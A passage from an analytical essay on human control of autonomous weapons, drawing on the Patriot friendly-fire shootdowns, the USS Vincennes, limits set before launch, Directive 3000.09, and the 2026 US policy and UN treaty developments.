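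This account fits CNA's version better than Lewis's, in which an operator approved a target that the system had recommended. It suggests that a working IFF might not have saved White, because the computer was tracking something other than his aircraft. But NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that a military investigation found that two batteries had mistaken the jet itself for a missile. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, had also described the jet as misclassified.

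The military investigation found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but its public summary did not explain how. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had enough evidence to destroy the interceptor in flight and did not. Hawley calls this hindsight and says that the crews in both cases did what the Army had trained them to do. He is probably right about the reprimand, because the director did not realize that he had ordered a shot and had only the interceptor's short flight to find out and destroy it.

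Patriot did well on the "always" side. Nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted eight successful interceptions and one probable one. But two of the 11 targets that American units fired on, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same month, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With so many friendly flights and so few missiles, an error rate of about one in 20,000 sorties was enough to produce that 18%.

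After White's death, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. A ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get that permission, and Hawley says the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. The order served the "never" side of the dilemma, but no more Iraqi missiles came, so commanders did not find out how much it would have weakened their defense.

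### Why supervisors lose the ability to step in

The Army general who asked for Hawley's study wanted to know how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very poor at this kind of work, for reasons that go beyond the individual crew.

An operator watching a screen on which nothing unusual happens cannot stay fully attentive for long. The longer the system performs well, the less reason he sees to check it. Because he is not doing the work himself, he also loses track of what is happening in the airspace. When an alarm comes, he has to work that out again before he can judge whether the machine is wrong, which uses up the minute he was given for judging. His skills also fade. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted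 that after 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles, some of the skills operators needed to follow other aircraft had "atrophied". Simulator practice helps, but the rare situations in which the operator matters most are hard to rehearse.

Patriot's design and the Army's practices made this worse. Engineers had adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly craft flew there, and commanders would have accepted great risks in a nuclear war. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, among allied aircraft, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. Operational tests had shown that it sometimes misclassified targets, but the Army did not include these warnings in the crews' training, which consisted mostly of rote drills. The Army also often put inexperienced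 people in key positions.

Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. Official policy requires "positive human control", but Hawley says nobody has ever clearly defined the term, and that developers and users think little more than a "warm body" at the console meets the requirement.

Two shootdowns by one weapon are a small sample, and Hawley was defending a view he had held for years. But he had set it out in a 1992 paper, so he cannot have devised it to explain the shootdowns. Similar mistakes also recurred in later tests of Patriot's software, particularly when operators faced situations they had not been prepared for.

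Hawley recommends harder training cases, crews who learn from experience when to distrust the system, and tests with real operators while engineers can still change the design. The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control. These changes would help operators make better use of a minute, but would not give them more time. Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation against a mass missile attack, because operators who checked each shot would let some missiles through.

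### The USS Vincennes

Returning the decision to humans does not solve the problem either. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf. The ship carried the Aegis combat system, but its captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire. All 290 people on board the airliner died, almost a hundred times as many as in the two Patriot shootdowns combined.

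The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds to decide after learning of a possible threat. His crew told him that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending toward the ship. The ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code. Fogarty thought that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data by a crew that expected an attack may have played a major part.

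They also knew that hesitating could be deadly. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American warship in the Gulf, the USS Stark, with two missiles. The Stark, whose Phalanx was on standby, did not fire in its own defense, and 37 sailors died.

The Vincennes shootdown shows that a human decision under a deadline does not guarantee "never". It is weaker evidence that automatic fire would have done better. Aegis had the correct altitude, but in automatic mode it would have followed whatever rules the same frightened crew had written. A rule covering any unidentified aircraft that approached the ship would have destroyed the airliner too. The human error was not inevitable either, since Captain David Carlson of the nearby frigate USS Sides followed the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat.

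### Whether speed also justifies automatic attack

Premise 2 is strongest for a ship facing a missile. If the crew waits five minutes, the ship may be gone, so the threshold for firing is very low. The interceptor usually destroys an uncrewed target, and it does so close to the ship. Even here, the need for speed does not justify automatic fire by itself. Safeguard and Patriot both had to act within minutes or seconds, but automatic fire was far more dangerous for Patriot because so many friendly aircraft were in the sky.

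A commander who sends weapons to look for tanks has more time because he usually chooses when to attack. Suppose human approval takes five minutes and 10 of 100 tanks get away in that time. He loses a tenth of his attacks, but he can look for those ten tanks again tomorrow. Bridges and runways can't move, so they will still be there after the delay. Even a ship's crew that must shoot down a missile within seconds can take longer to decide whether to strike the aircraft that launched it. Some targets are fleeting, such as a mobile missile launcher that drives off after firing, but that is as much a reason to make human approval faster as to remove it.

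Michael Horowitz argues in *When Speed Kills* (2019) that time pressure can come from the opponent instead of the target. If autonomous weapons let one side fight at machine speed, the other may fear losing before its people can react. Each side then has a reason to delegate more decisions to machines and, in a crisis, to strike first. This could weaken deterrence even if neither government wanted a war.

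This argument explains well why governments might automate attacks, but it is a poor reason to do so, because the race leaves both sides with less control and no more time. It also assumes that the first exchange decides the war. A force that can survive a first strike, such as nuclear-armed submarines, can wait before responding. The argument is most convincing when autonomous weapons fight each other directly, as in a battle between two drone swarms, because a side that needed human approval for each shot would lose many of the exchanges.

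Premise 2 therefore holds for defense against missiles and fast-moving swarms, and for a minority of attacks. In most other attacks, waiting for a human decision would let some targets escape but would not lose the war, so lack of time is a much weaker reason for automatic attack than jamming is.

### Counting delay as a risk

The same pressure affects the officials who decide whether troops may have a weapon at all. On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the supply of counter-drone systems to American forces, bases and infrastructure. Officials who review requests must treat any delay as an operational risk, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version,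 dated 5 November, requires them to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

According to ExecutiveGov's list of the main rules, an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. If nobody answers within 30 days, the applicant notifies the secretary's office. Legal reviews of weapons should take ten days once the reviewers have the necessary information, and officials should give interim approval when tests indicate a low or manageable risk.

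The memorandum governs how weapons reach the troops and does not change the rules on when to use them, so it does not shorten the time anyone has to identify a drone. Its reasoning also has merit, since officials who consider only the harm a weapon might do will underestimate the harm a drone might do while they deliberate. But a system of this kind makes refusal more awkward than approval, and a careful review before the war could have caught several of the faults that caused the Tornado shootdown, above all the broad criteria for recognizing a missile.

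The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* describes a rule that bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a "material change" creates a new risk. Much will depend on how officials apply this rule. When engineers carried Safeguard's automatic logic over to Patriot, the most important change was in the surrounding air traffic. A reviewer who looked only at the hardware would miss that kind of change. For example, a counter-drone weapon that is safe at a remote desert base could be dangerous beside a civilian airport.

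## Keeping unwanted attacks out without a live operator

Premise 4 is that nothing else fully replaces the operator's check on wrong attacks. If it is false, a force could let its weapons attack without a working link and without making wrong attacks much more likely. Before launch, a commander can set limits on where, when and what the weapon may attack, and institutions can try to keep unreliable weapons from reaching the commander.

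### Limits set before launch

| Limit | Wrong attacks it prevents | Wrong attacks it lets through | Cost to "always" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Those outside the boundary | Those inside it | Targets escape by crossing the line |
| Duration | Those made after the commander's information is out of date | Those made before time runs out | Targets that appear late escape |
| Target type | Those on objects unlike the target | Those on lookalikes, or on real targets that have surrendered | Real targets that look unusual escape |
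| Number of attacks | Those beyond the cap | Those before it | Right attacks beyond the cap are lost |
| Automatic shutdown | Those in conditions that designers foresaw and sensors can detect | Those in which the software is confidently wrong | An enemy can trigger it |
| Written instructions | Those a commander could foresee with time to think | Those nobody foresaw | Preparation takes time, and the plan may not fit the battle |

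Limits on area, duration and number are the easiest to enforce, because the weapon only has to compare a position, a clock or a count with a stored figure. But an area limit depends on accurate navigation. Suppose a commander draws a square 20 kilometers wide, and false satellite signals shift the weapon's estimate of its position sideways by 15 kilometers. Three-quarters of the area it then searches lies outside the square. Engineers can add sensors that track the weapon's movement and program it to break off the attack when their readings conflict with the satellite position, but then an enemy can stop the attack by sending false signals. A time limit is harder to defeat because an onboard clock needs no outside signal.

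A limit on target type relies on the same recognition software that the operator was supposed to check, and it leaves out much of what the operator would consider. A weapon that recognizes warships perfectly may hit a neutral one, or an enemy one moored beside a ferry. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the law of war requires attackers to avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, as well as identify the target.

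A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage from a shared fault. In the earlier example, 40 faulty weapons with 30 missiles each could make 1,200 wrong attacks. A cap of two attacks per weapon would cut that to 80. Capping the whole force at two attacks would require the weapons to keep a common count, which jamming could prevent.

Automatic shutdown works when the weapon can detect that something is wrong, for instance when its sensors disagree. It works badly when software trained in one environment gives confident but wrong answers in another, a failure that Americans for Responsible Innovation stresses. In the group's example, a model trained on overhead images of Houston would perform poorly on images of Russia or Germany. A rule that stops the weapon when confidence is low will not help if the software reports high confidence.

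### Two hours at sea and over a town

Suppose a commander sends 30 small missiles, all with the same software, to circle over a stretch of sea 20 kilometers square. They may attack only warships, and only for two hours. The area contains four enemy warships and ten civilian vessels. The software attacks 95% of the warships it encounters and 1% of the other vessels, and each missile hits what it attacks. On these invented figures, the commander can expect, on average, 3.8 attacks on enemy warships per mission and one attack on a civilian vessel every ten missions.

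Now suppose he sends the same missiles, with the same error rates, to attack military vehicles in a town of the same size. The town has four military vehicles and 2,000 civilian ones. He can still expect 3.8 attacks on military vehicles, but also 20 on civilian ones.

| Mission (illustrative) | Right attacks | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Sea, with limits on area, time and type | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Town, with the same limits | 3.8 | 20 |
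| Town, with at most four attacks as well | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| Town, with a shutdown if the missiles find more than six matches before attacking | 0 | 0 |

The cap of four attacks reduces the harm over the town, but five out of six attacks are still wrong. The shutdown rule prevents all the wrong attacks but also ends the mission. It works because finding about 24 matches where the commander expected four suggests that most of them are false. At sea the rule would almost never shut the weapon down by accident, though an enemy could trigger it with a few good decoys.

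An operator who caught half the wrong attacks would prevent one wrong attack in every 20 missions at sea and ten in every mission over the town. With the same software, the same operator would therefore prevent 200 times as many per mission over the town.

The figure for the sea assumes that the software's mistakes are independent. If the ten civilian vessels belonged to one fishing fleet and had the same hull, the software might mistake all of them for targets, or none. The average would still be 0.1 wrong attacks per mission, but one mission in a hundred would have ten wrong attacks and the rest would have none. The shutdown rule would then be valuable at sea too, because 14 matches would trigger it.

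The commander also has to know what will be in the square throughout the two hours. A merchant ship at 30 kilometers an hour can cover 60 kilometers in that time, so he must check the square and everything within 60 kilometers of it, about 16,500 square kilometers. If he cuts the mission to 20 minutes, the distance falls to 10 kilometers and the area to about 1,500 square kilometers. But a warship at 50 kilometers an hour needs 24 minutes to cross the square, so a short mission may miss one that is about to enter. Over the town, even a two-minute limit would not keep his information current, because a bus can come around a corner in seconds.

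### Instructions written in advance

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes that commanders record their decisions in an "advance control directive". The idea comes from advance care directives, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. A commander would likewise decide while he had time to think, and the weapon would act later, when events moved too fast for him to follow or too slowly to hold his attention.

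Before signing, he would work with the weapon in simulations, exercises and trials. Simulators would slow down a fast weapon's choices so that he could examine each one, and speed up the long, uneventful voyage of an underwater drone. He would study how a swarm behaved across many simulated risks. The directive would then act as an explicit contract that investigators could examine after an accident.

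This could prevent mistakes that commanders make because they don't understand their weapons. Slow, realistic simulations might, for instance, have shown Patriot's commanders before 2003 that the system misclassified friendly aircraft. But Devitt's main aim is to keep people responsible for attacks rather than to prevent wrong ones, and knowing who approved an attack on the bus does not protect its passengers.

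Devitt also accepts that people are not morally responsible for results they could not have foreseen. Her directive is therefore weakest in unforeseen situations, where a live operator is most needed, and she leaves open whether autonomous weapons can be predictable enough. The medical comparison is also limited because a commander makes decisions about other people, not about his own body as a patient does. And while a doctor can judge whether a patient's instructions fit the situation, software applies the commander's instructions literally.

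### How the limits compare with nuclear safeguards

Area and time limits resemble the flight sensor in a missile warhead, because both check something measurable before the weapon can do harm. Nuclear weapons did not have to work in a fire or crash, so their designers had an easier problem in one respect. Smoke, jamming and decoys are just as abnormal for targeting software, but commanders most want an autonomous weapon to work in those conditions, so one that shuts down whenever the battlefield becomes confusing will often be useless.

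A PAL also separates the person who wants to fire from the person who sends the code. With an autonomous weapon, the commander who draws the attack area on a map usually wants the attack to succeed, and nothing in the weapon stops him from making the area too large. An army could require a superior to approve the limits and could lock them with a code, which would restore some of a PAL's protection but also some of its delay.

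Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders come closest to Devitt's proposal. In both cases the written instructions may not fit the event, and software is less likely than a general to detect the mismatch. But software will not strike early, as a general like Curtis LeMay might if he disagreed with the rule about when to fire.

Premise 4 is therefore true as worded, because an attentive person can sometimes recognize a mistake that nobody foresaw when setting the limits. But the premise matters much less where the limits leave few wrong targets to hit. On an open stretch of sea that the commander has just searched, the limits prevent most of the wrong attacks that an operator would have stopped, but in a town they prevent very few of them.

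### Review and testing under Directive 3000.09

In addition to the commander's limits, the United States requires an extra review by senior officials for some weapons, which Directive 3000.09 identifies. *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) explains that the directive bans no type of weapon, though many people inside and outside the Pentagon have thought that it does.

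Three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development. They check that its design leaves room for "appropriate levels of human judgment", keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also require a testing plan and a preliminary legal review. Three officials must approve the weapon again before troops receive it, based on realistic tests that include enemy countermeasures. Operators must have proper training, engineers must be able to correct the software quickly, and someone must monitor changes in how and where troops use the weapon.

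The missiles in the sea example would need this review. Under the Department of Defense directive, a general class of targets does not count as a specific target group, so a weapon set to look for "warships" is autonomous even if an operator chose the class.

The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons from the senior review if they defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and target equipment, not people. These weapons still go through ordinary testing. The exemption makes sense when there are only seconds to respond, but Patriot, which made mistakes in 2003, is roughly this kind of weapon.

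A substantial change in a weapon's software, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures requires a new review. Under this rule, moving Safeguard's logic into Patriot's crowded airspace would have required one if Patriot had not been exempt.

The directive's definition of failure reflects the always/never dilemma. It states that reducing failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". Officials must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still allowing the weapon to carry out its mission. The Pentagon sets numerical limits on acceptable risk for nuclear weapons, such as one in a million per accident, but the directive gives no figure and leaves an under secretary to oversee minimum thresholds.

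Testing can demonstrate only modest reliability. To be 95% confident that a weapon picks a wrong target less than once in 10,000 engagements, engineers would need about 30,000 trials with no such error. The result would hold only for conditions like those in the trials.

Outsiders can't tell how strict the review is in practice. According to a report that Kahn cites, no weapon was known to have gone through it as of 2019, and in 2023 she saw no evidence that this had changed. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has since required the Pentagon to report every year on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and to notify Congress of any waiver.

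A survey of Pentagon AI projects gives reason to doubt that written rules are enough. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a 14 October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The division that helps teach those principles had filled only three of its ten authorized posts. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and the principles come from a memo, which is weaker than a directive. Still, the uncertainty about monitoring matters, because continued monitoring would reveal when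 a weapon that works in one place fails in another.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline was therefore 3 September.

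Some people who were not seeking looser rules also supported an update. At a Senate hearing in May, described in Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026), the Republican senator Joni Ernst said the military was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive was not designed for. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed that it "absolutely needs updating", citing new capabilities, what adversaries could do and lessons from the war with Iran.

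Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, raised worries about haste in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June. Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons, or AI systems that recommend targets, from causing friendly fire. He also asked how the Pentagon would protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether it had told allies about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory.

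Gallego's most original question was whether an adversary might cause such an accident on purpose. If an enemy tricked an American weapon into killing a host country's civilians, that country might close its bases or airspace to American forces, which would help the enemy far more than the loss of one weapon would. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. About a week after he wrote, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that he had not yet received any.

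No revised directive seems to have been published by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text is the latest outsiders can examine. The Pentagon could have changed the directive privately, since the duty to notify Congress does not require publication. According to Bloomberg News, the department revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it.

A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires human judgment about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which need not include manual control of each attack. The official may have been describing current practice. Tan's example is the Altius, a drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself, though its manufacturer's chief executive said in 2023 that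 an operator still makes the final decision to attack. A new policy could remove that kind of limit without any change to the drone.

### Proposals in Congress

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes an attempt to put such limits into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defense act on 10 June. The draft would make the directive's review process law and require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. Weapons would have to keep records of how they selected targets. The draft would also ban using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

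The draft's most useful provision may be a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. A shared fault may cause wrong attacks too rarely for a military to notice the fault in time, but near misses may be more common and could reveal it earlier. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

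The House committee's version, approved on 5 June, would require the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but would give the department more discretion. As of June, the Senate draft had not reached the floor, and Liang considered its final passage uncertain.

A stricter U.S. Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would let a weapon attack only within a set time, area and group of potential targets, and the weapon could not widen those limits without a human's permission. If it could not stay within them, it would have to stop until a commander had reviewed the problem. One designated commander would be responsible for each attack or class of attacks. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the bill on 8 June, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee.

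The bill would also restore and broaden the 2012 rule on lost communications, which the 2023 directive omits. An uncrewed weapon that lost its link could attack only targets that an operator had already selected. The wording leaves unclear whether selecting a type of target is enough, because it mentions "general classes" of targets as well as individual ones. If selecting "warships" beforehand is enough, the missiles in the sea example could go on attacking without a link. If an operator must have selected each ship, an enemy could stop the missiles with a jammer. The stricter reading seems closer to the bill's purpose, and it would give up much of "always" even where the risk to civilians is small.

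Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that an AI system meet standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability before the Pentagon signs a contract for it. Its maker would document its tests, representative training data, known failure modes and suitable uses. The group argues that the conditions for human oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, so buyers must examine the design while they can still refuse it.

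That is a good reason to check early, but a certificate covers only one version of the software, and developers in Ukraine have to keep retraining theirs. Requiring a new certificate for each update would make it harder to meet the "always" requirement that the weapon work when needed, while requiring none would soon mean that the weapon in use was no longer the one certified.

The group would also require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous attack, with exceptions for urgent defense and waivers for commanders. Five seconds would prevent completely automatic approval but leave very little time to discover a mistake, far less than the crew that mistakenly shot down the British Tornado had, which was about a minute.

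### A new command and a disputed contract

The Pentagon is reorganizing to field these weapons faster. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memorandum of 30 November sets a date of 1 October 2027 for a new four-star command to begin operating. The command would bring together the military's scattered drone programs. Officials plan to discuss its powers with Congress by the end of December and send the president their choice of commander by 7 January. Creating the command requires legislation, but according to the memorandum, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

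The command's approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers. A single headquarters could also help prevent unwanted attacks, the "never" side of the dilemma, by training operators to one standard and warning every unit when one finds a fault. That will depend on its commander, because the mission as Vincent quotes it includes nothing about safety or wrong attacks.

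A supplier can also restrict how a military uses its product. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, rejected contract changes that would have removed limits on using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Liang describes the Pentagon's response in February and March 2026 as unprecedented coercion. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, an executive order ended the company's federal contract on 27 February, a judge in California issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, and an appeals court in Washington denied Anthropic's emergency request for a stay on 8 April. Senator Elissa Slotkin told the May hearing that Congress, not a private company, should decide the rules. A contract limit is a fragile check because the buyer can look for another supplier.

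### The talks in Geneva

National rules do not bind an opponent, so many governments want a treaty. They have discussed one for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In September 2025, according to The Cove, 42 states issued a joint statement in favor of "meaningful human control". The United States and Australia did not join it. The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which it deliberately keeps flexible.

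Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a resolution calling for negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

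The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument instead. They gave themselves two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) adds that the experts will recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the compromise a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are fair, since the parties have agreed to write rules but haven't agreed to make them binding.

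The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. This division fits the contrast between the sea and the town fairly well. Software can often identify a warship by its shape, but it can hardly use a person's shape to tell a fighting soldier from a farmer with a rifle or a soldier trying to surrender. The ban would weaken "always" because no weapon could attack infantry unless an operator chose the target. This would most affect an army facing mass infantry assaults under heavy jamming.

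### Whether strict rules or unreliable weapons cost more

The military case against strict rules is that an enemy may not follow them. If one side's weapons stop attacking when they lose contact and the other side's continue, jamming stops only the first side's attacks. The revised American targeting doctrine warns that fast-moving wars and rivals' advances may require completely autonomous systems. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that lawmakers have to consider what adversaries are doing and that any policy may be out of date within six months. The US government has also argued that automated targeting can strike more accurately and with less risk to civilians. If so, a strict rule could lead to more deaths on both sides.

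Americans for Responsible Innovation also argues on military grounds that a force that depends on unreliable autonomy gives the enemy a new weakness to attack, because an enemy can feed false data to software, deceive its sensors or learn to manipulate its behavior. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive at the Pentagon, told NOTUS he was less worried about a revision because he trusts the military to put reliability first. Commanders have an incentive to do so, but officials who must record every delay as a risk may feel it less strongly.

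Patriot is the best evidence that mistakes can reduce military power. The Air Force's order after Lieutenant White's death effectively took Patriot out of combat, so a failure of "never" led to a failure of "always".

An invented example shows when grounding a weapon after a serious mistake would cancel the advantage of autonomy. Suppose an autonomous weapon in service makes 20% more successful attacks than a supervised one that is never grounded, but each month in service it has a 5% chance of a mistake so serious that commanders ground it for three months. On average it is in service for 20 months out of every 23, and its advantage falls to about 4%. If the monthly chance is 10%, it makes about 8% fewer successful attacks than the supervised weapon. Better testing would then help both to prevent unwanted attacks and to keep the weapon available for wanted ones.

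That calculation holds only if commanders are willing to ground the weapon. They are most likely to do so when it hits their own troops or an ally whose bases they need. A country fighting for survival might keep using it whatever it hit, and its mistakes would then mainly harm the people it wrongly attacked.
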